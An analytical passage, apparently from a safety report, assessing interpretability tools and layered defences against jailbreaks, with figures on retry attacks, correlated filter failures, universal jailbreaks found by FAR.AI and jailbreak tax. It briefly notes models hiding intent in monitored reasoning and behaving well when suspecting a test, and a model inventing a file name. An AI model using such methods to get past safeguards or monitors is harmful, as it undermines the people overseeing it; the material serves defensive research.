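*Unstable Features, Reproducible Subspaces* (Gerasimov, Rusalev and colleagues, 2026) reports somewhat reassuring results from 96 sparse autoencoders (SAEs) trained on GPT-2, a small language model from 2019. On average, a feature found in one SAE reappeared in about 75% of the others. Many features reappeared in nearly all of the others, while a smaller group reappeared in almost none.

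Removing the unstable features worsened the model's predictions far less than removing a quarter as many stable ones, and the unstable features often responded to word fragments or punctuation. Together, they covered much the same part of the activations in each SAE, which suggests that each SAE had divided up the same information differently. However, Paulo and Belrose found that larger SAEs overlap less, so the overlap may be lower in the SAEs that companies use on their best models. An investigator can reduce the risk by training several SAEs and relying on the features that recur.

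In *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers*, Heap, Lawson and colleagues (2025) trained SAEs on language models with random weights. Adebayo and colleagues had applied much the same test to saliency maps. In many settings, the SAE features received automatic interpretability scores similar to those for trained models. A high average score is therefore poor evidence that an SAE has found anything the model learned.

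### Attribution graphs with missing steps

An attribution graph describes a readable approximation of the network, so it can leave out causes or show the wrong ones. *DifFRACT* (2026) measures how much is missing from these graphs for models that generate images. For FLUX.1[dev], the typical graph left about 20% of the target feature's strength unexplained, or 24% after the weakest parts were removed. When the researchers turned off individual sources in the original model, the effects had a median rank correlation of 0.64 with the graph's predictions, where 1 would mean the graph ranked the effects perfectly.

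The graphs for another model, SD3.5-medium, typically left over 40% unexplained. That figure exaggerates the difference because the model's features are much weaker, so a small error is a large percentage of them. The correlation was only slightly lower, at 0.57.

A graph can also predict outputs perfectly and still misrepresent how the model produced them. *Cross-Layer Transcoders are incentivized to learn Unfaithful Circuits* shows this with a tiny hand-built network that takes four true-or-false inputs. The first layer checks whether exactly one of the first two inputs is true, and whether exactly one of the last two is true. The second layer checks whether both conditions hold.

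The researchers then trained a cross-layer transcoder, an approximation of the network that is used to build attribution graphs and lets one feature contribute to every later layer. It reproduced the network's outputs for all 16 combinations of inputs without using any second-layer features, in effect memorising the answers. A graph based on it would show the inputs leading straight to the final answer, although the real network needs its second layer to produce that answer.

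A longer LessWrong account of the study explains why training encourages this shortcut. Training penalises the approximation for each active feature, but adds little penalty when an already active feature contributes to more layers. The account also reports a warning sign from Gemma 2 2B, a small Google model. Nearly all the contributions in cross-layer graphs came from the first two layers, whereas contributions were spread fairly evenly in graphs from approximations that treated each layer separately. This evidence is indirect because nobody knows the model's true circuits.

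An explanation that omits a step can lead an operator to make the wrong repair. In the museum example, a graph might show the visitor's claim to run the quiz leading straight to the secret answers, without the "authorised request" feature in between. The operator might then train the model to ignore that claim, leaving the model vulnerable to a visitor who poses as the museum's director.

### Manipulated explanations and leaked information

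Some explanations mislead because someone has tampered with them. Adebayo and colleagues cite two earlier studies that manipulated saliency maps, and *Fooling LIME and SHAP* (Slack, Hilgard and colleagues, 2019) showed that adversaries can make both methods produce misleading explanations. This matters most when whoever supplies the explanation has something to hide, such as a lender whose model discriminates. An auditor of such a lender needs to run the model, not just read the lender's explanations.

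Detectors that use attributions are not automatically harder to attack. AmI ("Attacks meet Interpretability") used attributions to detect adversarial examples in face recognition. *Is AmI (Attacks Meet Interpretability) Robust to Adversarial Examples?* (Carlini, 2019) concludes that it is not robust. Even attacks not designed to evade the detector reduced its detection rate to zero when the attacker accepted any wrong identification.

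*Attacks Meet Interpretability (AmI) Evaluation and Findings* (2023) replies that AmI is very sensitive to its settings, and that different settings made it effective against Carlini's attack. An adaptive attacker would account for the new settings, so this result does not establish that the detector is robust. It does suggest that one failed configuration may not be enough to rule that out.

Publishing explanations can also give away information about a model or its training data. One simple model, which Adebayo and colleagues use as an illustration, multiplies each of two inputs by its own weight and adds the results. Its gradient explanation consists of those two weights, so anyone who receives one explanation has the whole model. Each explanation of a large network reveals much less, but repeated explanations can still help someone copy the network or work out whether a particular person's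 record was in the training data. An operator who hides a monitor's scores from users should therefore be just as careful with its explanations.

### Whether explanations help people catch mistakes

Even a perfectly faithful explanation may not help the person who reads it. *Manipulating and Measuring Model Interpretability* (Poursabzi-Sangdeh, Wortman Vaughan and colleagues, 2018) reports four experiments in which 3,800 people estimated the prices of New York apartments with help from a model. The model used either two features or eight, and some people saw its formula while others saw only its predictions. Everyone got the same predictions for the same apartments, so any difference in people's estimates came from how the researchers presented the model.

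People who saw the formula of a two-feature model were best at guessing what the model would predict, but they were no more likely to follow good predictions than people who used an eight-feature model with its workings hidden. Seeing the formula also made people worse at catching a serious mistake. The model added $350,000 for each bathroom, so it greatly overvalued a one-bedroom apartment with three bathrooms. People who could see the formula corrected this estimate less than people who could not. The same thing happened in a second experiment with lower prices.

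The likely reason is that the extra detail distracted people from the unusual apartment. The difference nearly disappeared when a note pointed out how odd the apartment was. In another experiment, people made their own estimates before seeing the model, and those who saw the formula corrected the model's mistakes better than those in the earlier experiments did. This suggests that a reviewer should read a flagged conversation and form an opinion before looking at the monitor's explanation. The participants were members of the public recruited online, though, and trained analysts might cope better with the detail.

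Visual explanations have also misled people. *How Useful Are the Machine-Generated Interpretations to General Users?* (2020) asked people to guess which wrong label an image model had given a picture. In the second of two experiments, accuracy was 73% without the explanations and 63% with them. The explanations did the most harm when the model had confused similar objects or relied on the background, as when it labelled a bathroom without a curtain "shower curtain". Investigators hope saliency maps will expose this kind of reliance on the background, which is much the same fault as the X-ray models' reliance on markers.

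### Checking an explanation by experiment

An unreliable explanation can still be a useful hypothesis if the investigator tests it. Karvonen, Ong and colleagues (2026), in *Would this change your answer?*, give a clear example. They showed Gemma-3-27B some code containing this function:

randomNum(max, min) = floor(random() × max) + min

random() gives a number from 0 up to but not including 1, and floor rounds down, so randomNum(10, 2) returns whole numbers from 2 to 11. The model gave a wrong range, such as 2 to 9, in 26 of 30 attempts.

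One explanation is that the model treated the inputs as the limits of the range because they were named "max" and "min". If so, renaming them should make the error less common. When Karvonen and colleagues renamed the inputs "a" and "b", which does not affect how the function works, the error occurred in only one of 30 attempts. It also occurred with the names "upper" and "lower", but neutral names such as "multiplier" and "offset" suppressed it.

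This is convincing because the edit left the correct answer unchanged and the researchers repeated each version 30 times. The other names also make it unlikely that the result depended on something peculiar to "a" and "b". A single rerun with a different answer would have been much weaker evidence, since a model's answers vary even without an edit.

Karvonen and colleagues automated this process with an AI agent that looks for unexpected behaviour, runs 5 to 15 experiments on edited prompts, and proposes a cause, which a separate model then assesses. Each investigation costs about $1 to $2. In one, a model had invented a file name because it was instructed to reply with "NO other text". When the agent removed that instruction, the model pointed out that the file was missing. Karvonen and colleagues still expect many of the written explanations to be partly wrong or incomplete, so they rely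 on the measured results.

They also tested whether interpretability tools could help predict those results. Claude Opus 4.8 read a conversation and estimated whether a given edit would change the model's behaviour. Its predictions did not improve when it also had SAEs, natural language autoencoders (NLAs) or activation oracles (models trained to answer questions about activations). The tools usually detected both the suspected cause and the behaviour but hardly ever linked them. The NLA descriptions stated the connection for only 0.6% of the edits that changed the behaviour.

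Supporters of these tools often argue that they are mainly useful for suggesting hypotheses. Karvonen and colleagues looked at four published cases in which an NLA had suggested a cause, and found that Opus could guess each cause from a description of the behaviour alone. Four cases are too few to settle the matter. The tools have helped in earlier tests on models fine-tuned to have hidden habits, where unusual features stand out. This fits Wang and colleagues' experience with the toxic persona feature. The tools may therefore be more useful for finding out whether someone has tampered with a model than for explaining an ordinary mistake.

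Asking the model for a better explanation is not a reliable alternative. Karvonen and colleagues trained models on the explanations from their investigations. The trained models' self-explanations helped weak models predict the effects of edits, but misled stronger models with confident, specific predictions that were often wrong.

Experiments on prompts work only if the investigator can change the suspected cause. It is much harder to design one that tests whether a model behaved well because it privately suspected a test, since the suspicion may not come from any single phrase in the prompt. Developers often turn to interpretability tools in these cases, where they have the fewest ways to check the results.

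## Does stacking several layers stop a determined attacker?

Finding out why one layer failed helps an operator repair it. Until then, preventing harm depends on how often the other layers all miss the same attack.

### When layers miss the same attacks

Suppose a chatbot has an input filter, an activation probe and an output filter, and each misses 10% of attacks. If their errors are independent, the share of attacks that gets past all three is

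0.1 × 0.1 × 0.1 = 0.001

or 0.1%. A fourth layer of the same quality would cut that to 0.01%.

Now suppose that 5% of attacks defeat every layer for a shared reason. For instance, the developer may have trained all the layers on the same examples, none of which resembles these attacks. If s is the share of attacks with this advantage, and each of n layers independently misses a share m of the rest, the share that gets through is

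P = s + (1 − s)mⁿ

With s = 5%, each layer still misses 10% of all attacks if m is about 5.3%.

| Number of layers | Attacks that get through if errors are independent | Attacks that get through if 5% defeat every layer |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10% | 10% |
| 2 | 1% | 5.3% |
| 3 | 0.1% | 5.0% |
| 4 | 0.01% | 5.0% |

With three layers that each catch 90% of attacks, the shared weakness lets through about 50 times as many attacks as independent errors would, and a fourth layer hardly helps. Testing each layer separately would not reveal the difference, because each layer's catch rate is the same in both cases. The tester has to run the same attacks through all the layers and count those that get past every one.

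Even that count depends on which attacks the tester used. An adaptive attacker looks for a kind of attack that defeats every layer and then reuses it, which may get far more than 5% of their messages through. In 2025, FAR.AI's STACK study found that attackers could defeat several stacked filters protecting a language model.

Layers that work in different ways should share fewer weaknesses. Anthropic's probe and text classifier ranked jailbreak attempts less similarly than two text classifiers did, but nobody had designed those attempts to beat both together.

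Repeated attempts also help the attacker. If 0.1% of attempts succeeded, independently of one another, about 700 attempts would give an even chance of at least one success. At a 5% success rate, 14 attempts would be enough. Software can make 700 attempts quickly, although a monitor that links requests over time might notice them.

Adding layers can also block more requests from honest users. If any of three layers can block a request, and each wrongly blocks 1% of harmless requests, together they wrongly block up to 3%.

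### Ten attempts against a layered defence

*A Layered Input-Output Defense for Open-Weight Language Models under Adaptive Jailbreak Attack*, a November 2026 study, measured how well layers hold up when the attacker can try again. In its first design, the filter cleared 116 of 300 harmful requests, and those 116 accounted for 73% of the successful attacks. A cleared request was therefore about four times as likely to succeed as a flagged one.

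On a small Qwen model, 26.3% of a fixed set of attacks succeeded against this design. The rate fell to 20.3% when the researchers removed the filter and applied only one of the two protections to every request.

The final design has no such filter. It puts markers around every user message and tells the model to treat the text inside as data, then adds a reminder of the model's safety obligations. Afterwards, the model reviews its own answer. The researchers tested this on Qwen2.5-7B and Llama-3.1-8B, first with fixed prompts and then with a second language model that had ten attempts at each harmful request:

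| Defence | Qwen, fixed prompts | Qwen, ten attempts | Llama, fixed prompts | Llama, ten attempts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 34.0% | 74.3% | 21.7% | 47.7% |
| Safety reminder | 23.3% | 60.3% | 8.0% | 16.3% |
| Markers around the message | 20.3% | 56.7% | 7.0% | 31.3% |
| Both, plus a check on the answer | 9.7% | 45.0% | 4.0% | 11.7% |

The layered defence had the lowest attack success rate throughout, but on Qwen it still failed on nearly half the requests after ten attempts. On Llama, its advantage over the simple reminder could be due to chance. Results on the fixed prompts were also a poor guide to choosing a single defence. On Llama, the reminder and the markers performed almost equally well on those prompts, but the markers failed about twice as often once the attacker could retry.

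Most of the attacker's gain came from the extra attempts. In a smaller test on Qwen, the attacker beat the layered defence on 48 of 100 requests when it could read the replies and on 41 when it learned only that each attempt had failed. So making refusals less informative would probably help little here.

Retrying was still less effective than the independence formula would predict. If each attempt on Qwen had an independent 9.7% chance of success, ten attempts would defeat the layered defence on about 64% of requests, but the actual figure was 45%. For Llama, the formula predicts 34%, and the actual figure was 11.7%. These comparisons are rough because the attacker wrote its own prompts, but they suggest that the defences block some requests much more reliably than others. Correlation between attempts on the same request limits what an attacker gains by retrying, although correlation between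 layers makes the combined defence weaker.

The two input protections had some weaknesses in common. On Qwen, 73% of the requests that got past the markers also got past the reminder, compared with 60.3% of all requests. The published rates imply that only about 44% of the requests the markers stopped got past the reminder.

Checking the answer helped more than adding a second input protection. Against fixed prompts on Qwen, the attack success rate was 20.3% with markers alone. Adding the second input protection reduced it to 18.3%, and adding the answer check reduced it to 9.7%. A likely reason is that both input protections need the model to keep following an instruction while it reads the attacker's text, whereas the answer check is done separately from that text. However, the same model writes and checks the answer, so the checker probably has some of the same blind spots.

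The full defence refused 19.6% of harmless but suspicious-sounding prompts on Qwen, up from 9.6% with no defence, and 25.6% on Llama, up from 8.0%. These prompts come from XSTest, so the rates for ordinary traffic should be much lower. The answer check caused only 16 of the 49 wrongful refusals on Qwen and 4 of the 64 on Llama, so an operator who can add only one layer might choose the answer check.

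Both models are small, and a real attacker could make more than ten attempts. Commercial developers also use separately trained classifiers and probes, which should be harder to beat than a model that checks itself.

### FAR.AI's test of commercial systems

FAR.AI, a research nonprofit, tested four leading commercial models against the same 1,500 attacks for its *AI Security Leaderboard* in July 2026. It built the attacks by combining 67 jailbreak components, collected mostly from public sources. Software chose 1,000 of the combinations at random, and an experienced red-teamer put together the other 500.

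FAR.AI ran the test in stages to save money. In each of five domains (chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear, explosives, and cyber), it first tried an attack on eight harmful requests. If the attack succeeded on at least half, FAR.AI tried it on 24 new requests, and if it succeeded on at least half of those, on the domain's full set of 72. FAR.AI counted an attack as a universal jailbreak if it succeeded on at least 75% of the full set.

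| Model | Universal jailbreaks, 1,000 random attacks | Universal jailbreaks, 500 expert-guided attacks | Estimated cost of finding one by random search |
|---|---|---|---|
| Grok 4.5 | 63 | 385 | $58 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 18 | 231 | $278 |
| Claude Fable 5 | 0 | 0 | Over $14,000 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 0 | 0 | Over $14,000 |

Expertise made a large difference for the two weaker systems. On Grok 4.5, 77% of the expert's attacks were universal jailbreaks in at least one domain, compared with 6.3% of the random ones. FAR.AI found that the expert mostly exploited the same weak points more effectively.

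The real success rates may be even higher, because an answer counted only if three automated graders all agreed that it was harmful and relevant. People who checked 600 answers found that the graders had missed 23.6% of the successful attacks but had wrongly counted only 2.3% of the failed ones as successes.

FAR.AI calculated the $58 and $278 figures by dividing what it spent on random search by the number of universal jailbreaks it found. A real attacker may need only one, but has to confirm that it works reliably. A second estimate, which accounts for this and for some successful attacks being nearly identical, is $102 to $206 for Grok 4.5, depending on the domain, and $307 to $581 for Gemini 3.1 Pro. Both estimates assume that the attacker already has FAR.AI's software.

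Those ranges exclude biology, where random search found no universal jailbreak for any of the four models. So even the weaker systems were harder to break in biology, one of the domains developers have worked on most.

The $14,000 figure is a statistical lower bound. The test found no universal jailbreaks among 1,000 random combinations, which shows with 95% confidence that fewer than about 0.3% of all combinations are universal jailbreaks. An attacker who searched the same way would therefore expect to spend more than $14,000. Claude Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol have the same bound because it reflects the size of the test, so it does not show that they are equally secure.

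All of the attacks were fixed in advance. FAR.AI left out methods that repeatedly adjust an attack in response to a particular system because they would have cost too much to run at this scale, though it acknowledges that they can be especially effective against the best-defended systems. The two zero results are good evidence that these systems resist people who recombine known techniques, but weak evidence that they would resist an attacker who adapts.

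FAR.AI attributes the strongest results to more than a year of work on layered safeguards. This is plausible, and FAR.AI also found no universal jailbreaks for the previous models from Anthropic and OpenAI. But it tested each system as a whole, so its results cannot separate the effect of the outer layers from that of the model's own training to refuse.

### A minimum standard and the weakest model

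Version 1.0 of FAR.AI's Minimal Standard for Safeguards requires a system to withstand known or easily found versions of the common attacks, so that nobody can use them to reliably get usable help with mass-casualty weapons or cyberattacks. Meeting the standard does not guarantee security, but a system that fails it has weaknesses that other developers already know how to fix.

FAR.AI recommends meeting the standard with several layers: monitors for the model's written reasoning and internal activations, independent filters on inputs and outputs, and training that stops users from overriding the developer's instructions. It also advises developers to test combinations of attacks. This is sensible because a system that resists two techniques separately may fail when an attacker combines them.

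A strong system protects the public less if an attacker can switch to a weak one. *Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard* (2026) argues that the security of AI models as a group depends greatly on the weakest one an attacker can reach. An attacker has to get past every layer of a service, but if several services are available, succeeding against one is enough. If each of four services independently stopped 90% of attackers, about a third of attackers who tried all four would get past at least one.

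### Results for newer models

Developers have released new models since FAR.AI's July test. The *Frontier Hazard Tracker*, maintained by the AI security company Gray Swan, reports the chance that a single attempt gets past a model's safeguards. For GPT-6.2 Astra, tested in November 2026, that chance is 1.4% for chemical weapons and 2.9% for biological weapons. For Gemini 4 Neon, it is 5.7% and 6.2%.

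These figures cannot show whether either company has improved since July, because Gray Swan counts successful attempts and FAR.AI counts techniques that work across a whole domain. But the newest models still fail sometimes. If attempts were independent, an attacker seeking help with chemical weapons would have an even chance of success after about 50 attempts on GPT-6.2 Astra and 12 on Gemini 4 Neon. The results for Qwen and Llama suggest that the attacker would usually need more attempts, because some requests are much harder to get through than others.

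Gray Swan also runs public competitions. In the one that ended on 27 November 2026, between 0.3% and 11.4% of attempts succeeded, depending on the model. Artificial Analysis' *Toward a safer future* (2026) introduces another new measure, which combines tests of whether models answer harmless requests with tests of whether their refusals hold up against common attack techniques.

### Whether a jailbroken model is still useful

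An attacker who gets a model to answer still needs the answer to be right. Jailbreaks can make a model less capable, a loss that researchers call the jailbreak tax. If this loss were large enough, it would act as another layer of protection.

*Constitutional Classifiers++* gives some evidence that jailbreaks make a model's answers much less accurate. Cunningham and colleagues tested Claude Opus 4 on GPQA Diamond, a set of difficult multiple-choice science questions, using two jailbreaks of the kinds that had beaten Anthropic's 2025 classifiers. Its accuracy fell from 74.2% to 32.3% with one and to 49% with the other. The questions have four options, so 32.3% is not much better than the 25% expected from guessing. But because the two results differed so much, Cunningham and colleagues suspected that attackers could find jailbreaks that reduced accuracy less.

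Zhu, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Jailbroken Frontier Models Retain Their Capabilities*, found that stronger models lose much less. They tried 28 jailbreaks on five Claude models, using harmless science questions. For each jailbreak they tried ten ways of asking the questions and kept the best result, as a careful attacker might. These are the results on GPQA Diamond:

| Model | Normal accuracy | Average accuracy with a jailbreak | Share of accuracy lost |
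|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 64.6% | 39.1% | 39% |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 70.2% | 51.4% | 27% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 74.2% | 56.6% | 24% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 83.3% | 68.5% | 18% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 85.9% | 70.9% | 17% |
| Claude Opus 4.6, maximum thinking | 92.4% | 87.3% | 6% |

Sonnet 4.5 had the same normal accuracy as Opus 4 did in the earlier test, but kept more of it on average under attack. Cunningham and colleagues tested two elaborate attacks, while Zhu and colleagues averaged over 28, some of them simple, and gave the attacker the best of ten prompts. Because the tests differed, the results do not necessarily conflict.

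Most of the 28 jailbreaks encoded the request. Weaker models often failed to decode it, so they never attempted the scientific question it contained. Stronger models could usually decode the question and still had enough capacity to answer it.

For public safety, the accuracy a model keeps after a jailbreak matters more than the share it loses. On all five of Zhu and colleagues' tests, jailbroken Opus 4.6 at maximum thinking was still more accurate on average than Sonnet 4.5 without a jailbreak. An attacker would therefore do better to jailbreak the stronger model than to use the weaker one normally, even though the jailbreak makes the stronger model somewhat less accurate.

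However, most of these jailbreaks do not get past Anthropic's current classifiers, and several of those that often succeed greatly reduce the model's accuracy. The main exception is the automated attack that UK AISI reported in February 2026. On three protected models, it got past the classifiers for 92% to 100% of a small set of 25 harmful biology prompts. It reduced accuracy on the harmless tests by less than 5%, so an attacker with the resources to run it loses little of the model's capability.

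The tax may still be substantial for longer work. In a preliminary test, Zhu and colleagues gave an AI agent 30 open-ended, multi-step biology tasks. Nine jailbreaks reduced its score by 40% on average. Some of the agent's messages also reverted to plain text, which a monitor could have read. On a test about DNA cloning, even Opus 4.6 at maximum thinking fell from 97.0% to 73.2%. A better-designed attack might avoid some of these losses, so Zhu and colleagues advise developers not to rely on the tax when arguing that a model is safe.

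The seriousness of a jailbreak depends on how much it helps the attacker as well as how often it works. Ferreira (2026), in *New framework grades AI jailbreaks across capability gains*, reports that the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body, has proposed rating jailbreaks by the capability an attacker gains, the range of requests they work on and how easy they are to use. Security teams already rate software flaws in a similar way to decide which to fix first.

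### Two views of the contest

Red-teamers disagree about how reassuring recent progress on safeguards is. In *State of Jailbreaks*, a talk published in December 2025, Xander Davies of UK AISI said that the institute's red team had broken every model it had tried to, but had also seen real progress. One model took about 10 minutes to break with a known public attack, while another, released six months later, took more than seven hours.

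Davies attributes the progress mainly to targeted work by developers, such as separate classifiers. In data from a public competition, a model's general capability explained only about 10% of the variation in its resistance to attack. Protection was also uneven. The team needed about five hours to break one model's safeguards on biological misuse but only about 10 minutes for other kinds of harmful request. Davies expects attackers to keep developing more sophisticated methods and thinks the field is "a long way from cracking it" against dedicated adversaries.

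Adam Gleave, FAR.AI's co-founder and chief executive, was fairly pessimistic until recently, according to The Cognitive Revolution's *Is Offense or Defense Dominant?*, a summary of an interview about the leaderboard. Gleave now thinks careful deployment can contain the risk of terrible misuse, partly because of monitors that read a model's reasoning and internal states, and partly because Anthropic and OpenAI already have strong protection against misuse involving weapons of mass destruction.

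The two views are partly compatible. Davies addresses whether skilled people can break a system if they keep trying, while Gleave addresses whether society can contain the resulting harm. A safeguard that takes experts seven hours to break can fail every time against Davies's team and still stop nearly everyone else. FAR.AI's leaderboard does not contradict Davies, because its fixed attacks were a much easier test than a determined expert would be.

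Davies and Gleave differ more on how the contest between attackers and defenders will develop. Davies expects attackers to adapt to each improvement, while Gleave sees the newer kinds of monitor as a reason to expect defenders to do better than before. Results since Davies's talk partly support both views. UK AISI's automated attack defeated classifiers from both leading companies in early 2026, and expert red-teamers found universal jailbreaks for Anthropic's two-stage cascade. But nobody in Anthropic's bounty programme found a universal jailbreak for its later system, which includes a probe, and the best systems in FAR.AI's test resisted all 1,500 attacks.

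Gleave's optimism also depends on conditions that do not yet hold everywhere. Monitoring a model's reasoning becomes less reliable as models get better at controlling what they write there, which OpenAI and Anthropic have both observed. The developers with the weakest safeguards would also have to deploy their models carefully. According to the interview summary itself, damaging attacks will begin if current trends continue a little longer.

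At present, Davies's view is the safer basis for decisions about the worst harms, because a single successful attack could be catastrophic and no public test has shown that layered safeguards can withstand a skilled team with plenty of time. For more ordinary misuse, most attackers may give up if an attack takes hours instead of minutes.

### Why open-weight models cannot rely on these layers

Most of these layers are outside the model, so they protect it only while the operator controls the computer it runs on. Someone who downloads an open-weight model can run it without the input filter, the probe or the output check, and no operator can read the logs or ban the account.

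That leaves the model's own training to refuse, but people with the weights can also defeat that by fine-tuning the model until it stops refusing or by interfering directly with how it generates an answer. Davies reports much less progress against attackers with this kind of access, and the summary of the talk describes open-weight models as 15 times easier to break than closed ones.

Refusal training can also be weak on its own. Struppek, McIntyre and Pelrine (2026), in *Security Stress Test*, found that DeepSeek-V4-Pro, a leading Chinese open-weight model, refused every direct harmful request but complied with 98% to 100% of requests that used simple jailbreaks. They attacked the model through DeepSeek's own online service, so the results do not measure how much extra harm access to the weights allows. The results do show that a company's hosted service for an open-weight model can lack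 effective outer layers.

FAR.AI's leaderboard project illustrates how usable such a model is. The researchers used a jailbroken copy of DeepSeek-V4-Pro to produce a large set of harmful requests and examples of harmful answers. They rated the requests with open-weight models because commercial models often refused.

*New Independent Tracker Finds Wide Safety Gaps Between AI Models* (Whitehead, 2026) reports that open-weight models also fared worst in a comparison of how models behave as autonomous agents.

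A company that hosts an open-weight model can add its own filters and probes, like those in the layered defence built for Qwen and Llama. These protect the company's service against misuse by its users, but they don't affect anyone who downloads the same model.

The developer of an open-weight model also cannot repair copies that people have already downloaded. When someone finds a jailbreak for a hosted model, the developer can retrain a classifier and protect every user at once. An open-weight developer can release a better version, but attackers can keep using the old one, on which the jailbreak still works.

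Any lasting protection therefore has to be built into the model before release. One approach is to remove dangerous material from the training data so that the model never learns it. Another is to concentrate dangerous knowledge in a part of the model that the developer can remove. Gleave is optimistic about both. They would have to withstand an attacker who trains the model further on the missing material, with no monitoring in place.
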